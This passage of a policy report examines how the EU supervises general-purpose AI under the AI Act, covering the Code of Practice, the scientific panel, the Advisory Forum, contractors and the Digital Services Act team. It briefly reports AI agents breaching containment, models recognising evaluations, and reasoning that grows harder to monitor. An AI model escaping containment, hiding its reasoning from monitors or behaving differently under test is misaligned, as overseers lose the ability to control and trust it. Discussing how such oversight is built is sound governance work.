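On 1 August 2025, Euronews reported 26 initial signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A newsletter, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), put the number at 29 in February 2026. By September, the Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed only 21 names, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The lower figure does not prove that anyone left, because although companies can withdraw at any time, the Commission adds signatures only once it has confirmed them.

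Christoph calls Meta the most prominent developer that has not signed the Code, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either. These companies have the same legal duties as signatories but must show in some other way that they meet them. The European Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code is therefore the benchmark even for companies that have not signed it. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that when the Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026, it expected providers to have signed the Code or to have complied with its three chapters another way.

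Non-signatories create more work for the Office, because its staff have to understand each company's own method before they can judge whether it is good enough.

### From a company's framework to a report in Brussels

The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It leaves most of the work to the provider, which takes the following steps.

1. The provider writes a safety framework, a document that sets out how it will assess and reduce risks and who in the company is responsible. It sends the AI Office an unredacted copy.
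2. It identifies the risks of a particular model. Four are compulsory, the same four that the Office's July 2026 call for staff named, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The provider must also look for others, for example to public health or fundamental rights.
3. It sets risk tiers, which are levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
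4. It evaluates the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and adds a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.
5. It decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and hold the model back in the meantime if necessary.
6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the day of release.

The provider does not need the Office's approval to release the model. If the Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it first sends a shorter version explaining why it thinks the risks are acceptable. The Office's specialists might then not begin reading the test results until about three weeks after the public started using the model.

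The report itself should be quite useful to them, because Samwald and colleagues built in many of the questions an experienced tester would ask. The company from the earlier example, whose model failed all 20 simulated break-ins, would have to explain how it scored the runs and how it tried to draw out the model's full abilities. It would also have to include at least five transcripts chosen at random. If five of the 20 failures were really refusals, a random set of five would contain at least one of them about 81% of the time, and the Office could then ask for more.

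The Code also gives the Office some advance warning about future models. A company must estimate in its framework when one of its models will pass the highest tier its models have reached so far, and its reports must describe how it plans to develop the model they cover over the next six months. This partly makes up for the Act's exclusion of models that are still in-house. After release, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of the model's role, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

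### Duties that follow the science

The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" model evaluations. Its glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. If researchers find a better way to detect when a model recognises that it is being tested, the Code does not need to be amended. A provider that keeps using the old method will eventually fall short of its commitment, and it must update its report if the new method casts serious doubt on its earlier conclusions.

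The Code's wording refers to the state of the art, so unlike the Act's compute threshold, it can stay current without being amended, but only if someone can say what the state of the art is at a given moment. The safety chapter contains no list of approved methods. Providers must keep a justification for the methods they choose and provide it on request, and the AI Office needs someone who can judge whether that justification is sound. Otherwise, the companies would in practice decide what the duty requires.

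The Office follows developments in the field. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Office gave the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, an overview of recent capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The Office has to follow these trends before it can take the harder step of telling a particular company that its biological weapons test is a year out of date.

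The standard is also lower for safeguards than for tests. Safeguards only have to be "appropriate", and the glossary lets a company meet this standard by following best practice, which it defines as what providers of such models accept as best. There are only a few such providers, and if they all dropped an expensive safeguard, it could stop being best practice. The chapter's preamble limits this danger somewhat by adding that appropriate measures will often have to match the state of the art. The company must also still show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

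### Guidance instead of a revision

The AI Office has to review the Code at least every two years, so by the summer of 2027. It can also propose changes earlier, in response to new technology, new risks or experience with the law. But it cannot impose them on signatories, because each company decides whether to sign the new version. The Office would therefore have to consider that a much stricter code might have fewer signatories.

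The July 2025 text of the Code was still current in autumn 2026, even after that year's events, which included several serious incidents with AI agents. The Office has explained the text instead of revising it, which is faster and requires no signatures.

One channel is the Signatory Taskforce, which the Office set up in February 2026 and chairs. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July, the group discussed clauses in company frameworks that would let a provider change its safety approach if competitors released more capable and possibly unsafe models. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the Office told the companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. This was sensible, because if every company could relax its rules whenever a rival did, the frameworks would offer the least protection when competition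 was fiercest. However, "exceptional" is a vague limit, and the Office would have to decide in each case whether a company had exceeded it.

In October the Commission's digital department published a longer piece of guidance, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026). It explains how to read a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It also compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries and adds a detailed checklist. It appeared more than 15 months after the Code and almost three months after enforcement began. Guidance published this slowly is useful to a compliance department but will not keep up with new models.

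The lack of a revision has done less harm than one might expect because the drafters foresaw a good deal, some of which a group of generalists would probably have missed. Their list of possible sources of risk includes a model's ability to know that it is being evaluated. They also asked companies to report when a model's written reasoning becomes harder for people to read, since developers use that reasoning to monitor the model. OpenAI disclosed this problem in GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Code deals with the misuse of AI agents much more thoroughly than the Act does, and that its list of risks closely matches the problems agents cause.

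### The slower route through technical standards

The EU usually fills in technical detail through harmonised standards, including for high-risk AI systems. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the high-risk standards by April 2025. They were still unfinished when the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules. Christoph notes that the proposal tied the length of the delay to when the standards and the arrangements for checking compliance were ready. The final law used fixed dates instead.

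The Code took a little over nine months from the opening meeting to the final text. It was about two months late, but the duties it explains took effect on time.

This comparison is too favourable to the Code. The standards have to work for thousands of companies and for products as different as recruitment software and medical devices, and committees of national delegates have to agree on them. The Code's safety chapter applies to perhaps a dozen companies, and a few experts had the final say over its wording. A harmonised standard also gives companies stronger legal protection than the Code does.

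Another reason the Code was written quickly, and the more important one for supervision, is that its drafters did not have to agree on what level of risk is acceptable or which test result should stop a release. They required each company to answer those questions and justify its answers.

### Criteria that the companies set

Supporters of the Code see this as a reasonable compromise. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary published two days after the Code, argued that the Code turned the Act's general requirements into concrete standards that would probably push developers towards safer practices. There is a good case for letting companies propose the criteria, since they know their models best and researchers have not settled where the thresholds should be.

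But the companies had also shaped the form of the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI had safety frameworks before the Code existed, and both had revised them by May 2025, as the versions in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) show. An Oxford report, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, lists passages from the published documents of more than a dozen companies that match safety measures in the third draft. This overlap made the Code easier to sign, but it also means that some of its requirements describe what the leading companies were already doing. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that so much discretion for providers could weaken the limits on AI agents.

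*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) contains the most specific version of this criticism. Lena argues that many value judgements in a safety assessment, such as what counts as safe and when to stop testing, look like technical methods, and that companies make these judgements themselves without having to disclose them as choices.

One of Martino Lena's examples is OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra. The company counted a refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated network in 3 of 20 attempts, fails in 10 and refuses in 7. OpenAI's rule gives a success rate of 50%. A company that counted refusals as failures would report 15%, and one that left them out would report 23%. All three could describe their results truthfully, but the choice of rule could change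 the model's risk tier.

In another example, OpenAI released Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and relied mainly on the model's underlying good behaviour. Martino Lena also cites Anthropic's decision not to give the British institute early access to its Mythos 5.1 model, days before Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. This is a weaker example of corporate discretion, because the White House was asking American companies to withhold new models from the institute around the same time.

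Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a taxonomy of the points in a model's life at which such judgements are unavoidable. Companies would state what they chose at each point and why. The Office would not prescribe the answers, but it could compare companies, identify consistent outliers and challenge their reasons. It could write a first version from public documents.

The Code requires more than this criticism suggests. A company must tell the Office how it scored its evaluations, including how it treated refusals. It must also justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, describe how it decided to release the model, and, if no independent evaluator took part, explain why. Martino Lena acknowledges that parts of the Code require justification but objects that companies still decide how much to justify.

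Better testing can also remove some of the choices. If a company tests a version of the model without the refusal training, few refusals are left to classify. The Code already requires companies that have such a version to give some outside evaluators access to it after the model's release. Other choices would remain, since no experiment can determine how large a safety margin should be.

The taxonomy would still add two things the Code lacks. Companies currently describe their choices in their own formats, so an official who wants to compare how they treat refusals has to search several long reports. A common list would make the comparison quick. The public also sees only summaries, which companies have to publish only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. If the answers to the common list were public, outside researchers could do part of the Office's work.

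A taxonomy would not show whether a company's answers were true, because a company could fill in every line with careful, standard phrases and still have run a poor test. In November 2026 The Future Society, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. According to Uuk, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

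Martino Lena would introduce the taxonomy in the next revision of the Code, which could take until 2027 and would bind only the companies that signed it. The AI Office could start sooner by asking every provider, signatory or not, the same questions in its requests for information. It would need specialists to choose the questions and replace them as testing methods change.

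## The scientific panel of independent experts

The scientists who drafted the Code of Practice finished in July 2025. For the longer term, the AI Act provides for a standing body of outside researchers, the scientific panel of independent experts, to advise the AI Office and warn it about dangerous models. Article 68 establishes the panel, and Article 90 lets it issue qualified alerts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains most of the practical rules, including who may join and how the experts vote.

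### Sixty experts

The Commission appointed 60 members, the most the regulation allows. They serve as individuals for two years, a term the Commission can extend, and cannot send a deputy. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of research on AI or its effects, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. These areas include testing models, measuring the computation used in training, and protecting model weights from theft. The AI Office looked for much the same skills when it advertised its own posts a year later.

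Besides issuing alerts, the panel helps develop testing methods and advises on which models pose systemic risk. National authorities can ask for its help, and the Commission can appoint individual members to evaluate a model on its behalf.

Every EU country has at least one member on the panel, and none may have more than three. The upper limit also applies to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which follow many EU rules. At least four fifths of the members must come from these 30 countries, which leaves up to 12 places for the rest of the world. The European Commission filled 11 of them, and its list of members includes two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians and a Chinese researcher. The panel therefore gives the AI Office access to some of the experts whom the office's hiring rules exclude.

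Several members had already worked on AI policy. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald had helped lead the drafting of the Code, and Markus Anderljung and Charlotte Stix had written about EU policy on AI before the Act became law. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Balancing the panel by nationality does not guarantee that its members come from a range of institutions. Five members work or used to work at the same Cambridge research centre, according to the University of Cambridge, and they have five different nationalities.

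Members may not work for, or have a contract with, any provider of an AI system or general-purpose model. The regulation concerns ties that could affect a member's independence, which is a more sensible test than the wording of the call for applicants, which read literally would have excluded anyone with a paid ChatGPT subscription. Former employees of AI companies can join, such as Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024. Members must declare their jobs, consultancies and research funding from the past five years, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The funding question also covers the member's research institution, which is useful because a tester can be personally independent while their employer depends on a developer's money.

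These rules cover members' ties to companies but not to the regulator. In November 2026 the Commission's list of panel members still included Alessandro Abate, by then the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. Someone in both roles can quickly pass questions between the panel and the Office, but should probably not vote on an alert that they would then help the Office assess.

Membership is part-time and largely unpaid. The Commission pays members who lead or contribute to a task that the AI Office has requested, and it refunds travel costs. Members can also start work on an alert themselves, but the regulation provides no fee for that. This seems the wrong way round, because an unrequested warning about a danger the Office has missed may be the most valuable thing the panel can produce.

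### From a concern to a decision

Suppose a panel member doubts the earlier report of 20 failed break-ins, repeats the test on the public version of the model with better tools, and breaks in. Under the regulation and the European Commission's *Article 90*, the case would go through the following steps.

1. The member checks that there are grounds for an alert. The panel needs "reason to suspect" either that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. Members do not need the Office's permission to start preparing an alert.
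2. The member and any colleagues who join in collect evidence. If at least three members ask, the chair can have a hearing arranged with outsiders. The panel can also ask for the company's internal documents, but only through a rapporteur, the member whom the Commission has appointed to lead a task. A third of the panel, or 20 members, must authorise the request. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and if it agrees, the Commission can send it to the company.
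3. They write the alert, which must name a contact at the company and give the facts and the reasons.
4. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, so 31 of the 60.
5. The panel submits the alert through a secure channel, and the AI Office has two weeks to use its powers over the company or close the alert. If the Office asks for more information, the two weeks start only when it has received it.
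6. If the Office decides to act, it first informs the AI Board. A rapporteur and two other panel members then advise the Commission on the measure.

An alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). This might happen if a model is trained with less computation than the Act's threshold but is unusually capable for that amount.

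The regulation sets deadlines for the Office but none for writing the alert, voting on it or answering a request for documents. If the member's own tests are convincing enough, the panel could issue an alert within days and have a decision two weeks later. If it needs the company's documents, the Office's two reviews could take four weeks, plus the time the company takes to reply.

The Commission's draft regulation required a qualified majority for the panel to issue an alert. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), a response to the draft, objected to this because an alert does not automatically lead to action. The final text requires only a simple majority, but of all members, so missing the vote has the same effect as voting no. The panel can adopt a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless someone objects in time. This might help when many members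 are away, as in August.

The AI Office can investigate a systemic risk without waiting for an alert, but an alert sets a deadline. Once 31 experts have put their concern in writing, the Office must decide by that deadline whether to act, although it can still decide to do nothing. The regulation does not require it to explain why it has closed an alert, which is odd, because the Office must give reasons even when it refuses a request for documents. The Future of Life Institute had asked for a public summary of each decision, and for the publication of alerts without the names of the company and the model. The Commission adopted neither proposal.

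There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert. It has been able to do so only since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*. The Commission's report on the panel's November meeting mentions no alerts. This is fairly weak evidence that there were none, because the Commission does not have to publish alerts and outsiders might never find out about one.

### A late start

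The Commission appointed the panel 22 months after the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It adopted the regulation setting up the panel in March 2025 and opened the call for experts on 16 June with *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (European Commission, 2025). Applications closed on 14 September. The Commission then took eight and a half months to choose the members, more than a third of their two-year term, and announced their names on 1 June 2026.

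By then, model providers had been under legal duties for ten months and Anthropic had announced Mythos. The delay deprived the Office of advice in a year when it also had no lead scientific adviser, although the panel could not have issued alerts in that time anyway because its power to do so did not yet apply. The same thing could happen again in 2028. The first selection took almost a year from call to appointment, so the Commission would have to open the next call by about the middle of 2027 unless it renews most of the members.

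The panel's first prominent task was a special meeting with Commissioner Henna Virkkunen on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which companies had lost control of AI agents. The experts also discussed AI that improves itself and whether developers can still monitor what their models are doing.

They then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment (the technical barriers around it). The Commission also asked whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and security. Uuk notes that another question concerned reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which was one of the subjects of the special meeting.

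On 23 November, almost six months after the panel was appointed, its experts met in person for the first time. The AI Office described its enforcement work and said where it needed scientific help, and members could propose their own topics. They were still deciding the scope of their first projects, which concerned evaluations, cyber risk, loss of control, manipulation and other social risks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These are sensible subjects, and all but evaluations correspond to the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess.

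The questions to the companies came much faster. Within about six weeks of the special meeting, formal requests included concerns raised by academics, which is unusually fast for scientific advice to have that kind of effect. A company that gives a misleading answer to such a request risks a fine.

### Credible, relevant and fair

Research on science advice can help in judging how well the panel is likely to work. *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, a 2003 article by David Cash and colleagues that drew mainly on environmental policy, argued that scientific information influences decisions when people see it as credible, salient and legitimate. Advice is credible if it is technically sound, salient if it bears on the decision an official has to make, and legitimate if those affected believe the experts produced it fairly. Improving one of these can damage another. For example,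 an adviser who works with officials every week learns what they need but starts to seem less independent.

The political scientist David Guston described how a "boundary organisation", which sits between science and politics and answers to both, can ease this conflict. The scientific panel resembles one, but it answers mostly to the Commission, which selects the members, appoints the chair on the members' recommendation and can dismiss experts who break the rules. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, provide the secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its own rules of procedure. Scientific academies do not nominate members, and the panel's accountability to other scientists depends on publishing its opinions so that they can criticise them.

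This closeness to the Office makes the panel's advice relevant. On 16 November 2026 the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group published a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, which recommended that Europe expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. This is good advice for whoever writes the next budget, but it is of little use to an official with an open case against a particular company. The panel's question about breaches of containment, by contrast, fed directly into such a case.

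Relevant advice does not necessarily change what politicians say. On the day of the special meeting, Virkkunen described the EU's existing rules as perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). Less than two weeks earlier, The New York Times had reported that the law was unclear on one of the main incidents, because the Act generally exempts tests before a model's release (summarised in Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). The experts may have agreed with the commissioner, but if they did not, they had little time to persuade her.

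The panel has strong technical credentials on paper. It has more members than the AI safety unit has staff, and they cover fields in which the unit, which leans towards cybersecurity, may have little expertise. Its weakness is restricted access to information. When the Commission obtains documents at the panel's request, only the rapporteur and the contributors to that task, normally three people, may read them, and only for a limited time. The Office can also refuse access if it sees a security risk.

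For an alert based on confidential documents, at least 28 of the 31 necessary votes would have to come from experts who had not read the evidence. They would have to trust three colleagues, and a cautious scientist might well abstain, which counts as a no. Restricting access is reasonable because a developer's unreleased test results are valuable, and 60 people in more than 30 countries could not easily keep them secret. A compromise would be to let perhaps ten members with relevant expertise read the documents and report to the others.

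The panel's access also depends on the Office it is supposed to warn. Only a rapporteur appointed by the Commission can ask for documents, and the Office decides whether to pass the request on. The Office reports its decisions to the AI Board, so member states would at least notice a pattern of refusals. In the autumn of 2026 the panel did not need this procedure, since the Office was already writing to the companies and took the panel's questions into account. The Commission has not said whether the experts will see the answers. If they do not, they will be unable to judge whether OpenAI and Anthropic evaded the questions they helped to ask.

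The panel's fairness looks different to the public and to companies. The public can read the members' declarations of interest and, unless they contain business secrets, the panel's opinions and recommendations. This makes the panel more open than the committees that write the EU's technical standards, though alerts remain secret, which is the main gap. A company has no right to be heard before the panel votes, although it can defend itself before the Commission imposes a fine. Some developers may also feel that the panel has already made up its mind, because its best-known member, Bengio, has warned for years about the dangers of AI. The requirement to give facts and reasons in an alert is the best protection against that suspicion.

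Time may be a bigger constraint than any of this. The Commission expects members to attend meetings systematically, prepare for them and comment on documents, but most members have full-time university jobs. If every member gave two days a month, the panel would provide 120 working days a month, roughly the output of six full-time specialists. That would be a welcome and inexpensive addition to a unit of about 40. But members would have to fit the work around their other duties, and the rules don't require anyone to be on call for emergencies, such as an AI agent breaking into a company's network.

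Because its 60 researchers read papers and talk to colleagues, the panel is well placed to notice a new risk, probably better placed than 40 officials. It can also tell the Office what to ask. But the Office needs its own staff or a contractor to read hundreds of pages of test logs over several weeks.

### The Advisory Forum

The panel is easy to confuse with the AI Act's other advisory body, the Advisory Forum, because the Commission appointed both on the same day. The forum has 174 members with a stake in the law, drawn from industry, civil society and academia, according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) notes that the EU's cybersecurity and fundamental rights agencies and the standards bodies have permanent seats.

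| | Scientific panel | Advisory Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 individual experts | 174 members from companies, civil society and academia |
| Ties to AI companies | Barred if they could affect independence | Companies have seats |
| Subject | Mainly general-purpose models | The whole Act, including standards |
| Formal warning | Qualified alert, which the AI Office must process within two weeks | None |

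The panel can judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability is sound, while the Forum can tell the Office whether a small company will understand a new form, or how a rule on border control affects migrants. The Forum also adds some fairness that a panel of scientists cannot, because it gives people who will live under the rules a say in how officials apply them. But many of its members have interests to defend, so the Office has to treat their technical claims with more caution than the panel's.

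The Forum was as late as the panel, and its absence caused more protest. Applications closed in September 2025. By April 2026 the Commission had still not announced the members, and 35 organisations and researchers asked the AI Office for a timetable (EDRi, *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum*, 2026). The signatories included Amnesty International, the European consumer organisation BEUC and EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

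Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* gives the full text of their complaint to the Office's head, Lucilla Sioli. The signatories wrote that without the Forum, the Office and the national governments on the AI Board discussed prohibited practices and high-risk systems largely between themselves. Outsiders needed contacts and a presence in Brussels to contribute, which large companies have and small charities often lack. The signatories also wrote that the Forum could have advised on changes to the Act itself. That opportunity had nearly passed when the Forum first met on 19 June 2026, less than six weeks before the Digital Omnibus took effect.

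At its second meeting, on 16 November, the Advisory Forum adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents the non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes, of the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata, represents the commercial ones. The AI Office suggested AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for the Forum's advice.

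The panel's work on loss of control also covers agents, so the two bodies could duplicate each other's work or, with some coordination, divide the subject between them. The panel's chair and vice-chair attended the Forum's meeting to discuss how to work together. Two days later, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lázaro Cabrera briefed the member states, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

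## Expertise from contractors, other EU bodies and staff placed in AI companies

The scientific panel works part-time, so others have to do the long testing jobs. The AI Office paid outside organisations to do some of this work while it was still recruiting, and other parts of the Commission already employ scientists who test AI. In October 2026, Hungary made the more radical proposal of placing EU experts inside the AI companies.

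### The €9 million tender

In 2025 the AI Office offered contractors €9,080,000 to help it assess the risks of general-purpose models. It split the work into six lots, five of which cover particular types of risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The values of four lots come from *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a forum post that presented the tender as a missed opportunity for AI safety groups. The last row shows the remainder of the total after those four lots.

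| Lot | Value |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8 million |
| Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Sociotechnical risks, plus a lot not tied to one risk | €2.28 million together |

Sociotechnical risks are harms, such as discrimination, that depend on how people and institutions use a model. The other four named risks are the ones the Code of Practice requires providers to assess for models with systemic risk.

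FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it would lead the work on weapons for three years. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. Three subcontractors add threat modelling, weapons expertise and test engineering.

The consortium first holds workshops with the AI Office on how someone might use a model to cause harm. One scenario might be a person with little training who wants to grow a dangerous virus. The experts would break the project into steps, ask where a model's help would make a significant difference, and set a threshold for how much help is too much. They would then build or adapt tests for those steps and run them on frontier models. FAR.AI also promised regular briefings on new models, incidents and ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

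The consultancy Technopolis leads the work on sociotechnical risks, with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO, the nonprofit Algorithm Audit and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). The partners are to provide a method for modelling these risks, a toolkit for checking compliance, regular monitoring reports and extra evaluations when the Office needs them. Technopolis had already helped the Office prepare the Code of Practice.

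Outsiders cannot tell how much of this the contractors had delivered by December 2026, because the results go to the Commission. Some of the secrecy is deliberate, since the contractors must build new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission", according to AuftragSelect's *artificial intelligence act*, a copy of the tender notice. If a developer knew the questions in a test for dangerous knowledge, it could train its model to answer them wrongly without making the model any safer.

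If all the contracts last three years, the Office is spending only about €3 million a year on them, or roughly 4% of the British institute's budget. The weapons lot comes to €600,000 a year for six organisations, enough for perhaps one specialist at each.

Buying this help was faster than most of the Office's hiring. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reported that bids closed on 25 August 2025. Technopolis held its first project meeting about five months later. But the contract runs to the end of 2028 and is based on a specification from mid-2025. If METR's trend holds, the tasks that AI agents can complete will become about 64 times longer between those dates. The briefings and extra evaluations may therefore be more useful than the planned deliverables.

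More money might not buy much more help immediately, because few organisations do this work. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the AI Office's own team. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. The EU contract was SecureBio's second major government award for biological evaluations, after one from the American institute CAISI (SecureBio, 2026). The EU benefits from that experience, but the EU and the US may both miss a danger that SecureBio overlooks.

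### Testing a model on the Commission's behalf

The contractors can test any publicly available model, but they cannot make a company give them deeper access. The Commission has to appoint independent experts under Article 92 of the AI Act to compel that access.

Suppose the Office has obtained the transcripts of the 20 failed break-ins and still doubts the company's conclusion. It consults the AI Board and may begin a structured dialogue with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission then sends the company a request for access, with reasons and a deadline, and appoints the experts. They can come from the scientific panel or elsewhere, but must meet the panel's standards of expertise and independence. The experts retry the break-ins with better tools and report back, and the Commission decides whether their findings justify an order.

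The wording of the access request largely determines how good the test will be. Experts using an ordinary API would meet the same refusals as any customer, and the company's filters might block their attempts before they reached the model. The request therefore has to specify the tools the model may use, enough computing time for hundreds of attempts, and a version of the model without refusal training.

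### The Joint Research Centre

The Commission also has scientists outside the AI Office, at the Joint Research Centre, who are studying the capabilities, limitations and risks of leading Chinese, American and European models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that the centre runs the Chinese models on its own secure computers and has not asked their developers for special access.

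The centre can test an open model for as long as it likes, without a legal request or a contract, and without telling the developer. However, the strongest models are closed, so the centre needs their developers' cooperation or an Article 92 request to see more than a customer can. A Commission official said that safety and security were not the main focus of the study. The AI Office can use the centre's staff and machines, but it would have to ask specifically for tests of systemic risk.

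The centre is also building a testing platform with the EU's cybersecurity agency, due by the end of 2026. Energy companies, banks and hospitals will be able to use it to try AI tools on mock networks. The platform will mainly help organisations that use AI, but the engineers who build the platform will gain experience that a supervisor could use.

The part of the centre more relevant to enforcement is the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in 2023. Its data scientists and social scientists help the Commission enforce the Digital Services Act by examining how platforms' algorithms choose what people see. According to the European Commission, it also has a place on the AI Board. Its staff are close to the enforcers but not fully embedded among them, because they belong to a science service rather than to the case teams.

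### What the Digital Services Act team shows

The Commission's team for the Digital Services Act is older and larger than the AI Office's enforcement units, but it also had trouble hiring. *Commission to step up fight against disinformation* (Table.Media, 2025) reported that the team had 150 people when Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised to expand it to 200 by the end of 2025. Euronews reported that a spokesperson put the number at 127 in April 2025, perhaps because the two counts defined the team differently. The Commission was then looking for 60 more people, including data scientists. Even if nobody left, those hires would have brought the team from 127 to 187, short of the promised 200.

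The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) sets out the supervisory fees that the largest platforms pay, which help fund the Commission's team. The Commission admitted that, even with this funding, its recruitment in 2024 took longer than expected. Charging AI companies similar fees would therefore not be enough to speed up the AI Office's hiring.

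Enlarging an enforcement team can also provoke opposition. Steger and Khan (2025), members of the European Parliament from two far-right groups, attacked the planned growth in a question to the Commission titled *DSA recruitment drive setting the stage for a powerful Brussels censorship machine*. Testing whether a model can break into networks is less open to the charge of censorship than policing disinformation, but work on manipulation or elections could attract the same criticism.

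The larger team started cases quickly. The duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened proceedings against X, followed by TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. Christoph attributes this speed to the team's size and its members' experience of competition law. But by April 2025 the Commission had not completed any of the investigations it had opened since December 2023. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, almost two years after opening that case.

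The Commission fined X over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. Officials could establish most of this without studying an algorithm, and they left the allegations about illegal content for later. Even with technical staff available, the simpler allegations took two years, partly because a company has the right to see the evidence and answer it. A frontier developer may replace its best model several times in that period, so interim tools such as binding commitments are more attractive to the AI Office than a fine at the end of a long case.

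### ChatGPT under two laws

The two teams now supervise the same product. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as the first AI chatbot to face the strictest duties under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has four months to comply, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function alone had 159.1 million, according to Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT’s DSA designation means for OpenAI and the EU*.

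The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and treats it as a search engine, although many conversations involve no web search. OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to minors, health, elections and public security, pay for independent audits, and give researchers access to data. According to GRC Report, the designation also lets the Commission investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and, where applicable, related systems. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can inspect a company's premises, which the AI Act does not allow for models. The platform team may therefore be able to obtain evidence that the AI Office cannot.

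Uuk reports that Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix. Böswald sees the Digital Services Act as the main law for risks from ChatGPT's design and use. The Digital Services Act does not regulate how OpenAI trains the model, so the AI Act has to cover training. OpenAI can use its AI Act documents when it assesses the product, but they cannot replace the assessment.

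For example, a model evaluation of political persuasion can measure how far the model shifts people's opinions in an experiment. To judge the risk to an election, officials also need to know how many people ask ChatGPT about candidates and how the finished product responds. A shared matrix would list such a risk once and record which team holds which evidence. Without it, each team could assume that the other was dealing with the problem. The matrix should be easy to set up, because both teams belong to the same department of the Commission.

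### Putting experts inside the companies

None of these teams sees a model while its developer is still building it. In an informal discussion paper in October 2026, Hungary proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts who would take part while a company was developing and testing a model, and would assess its risks. They could intervene if necessary, and even slow or stop the development of a model they considered dangerous, according to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*.

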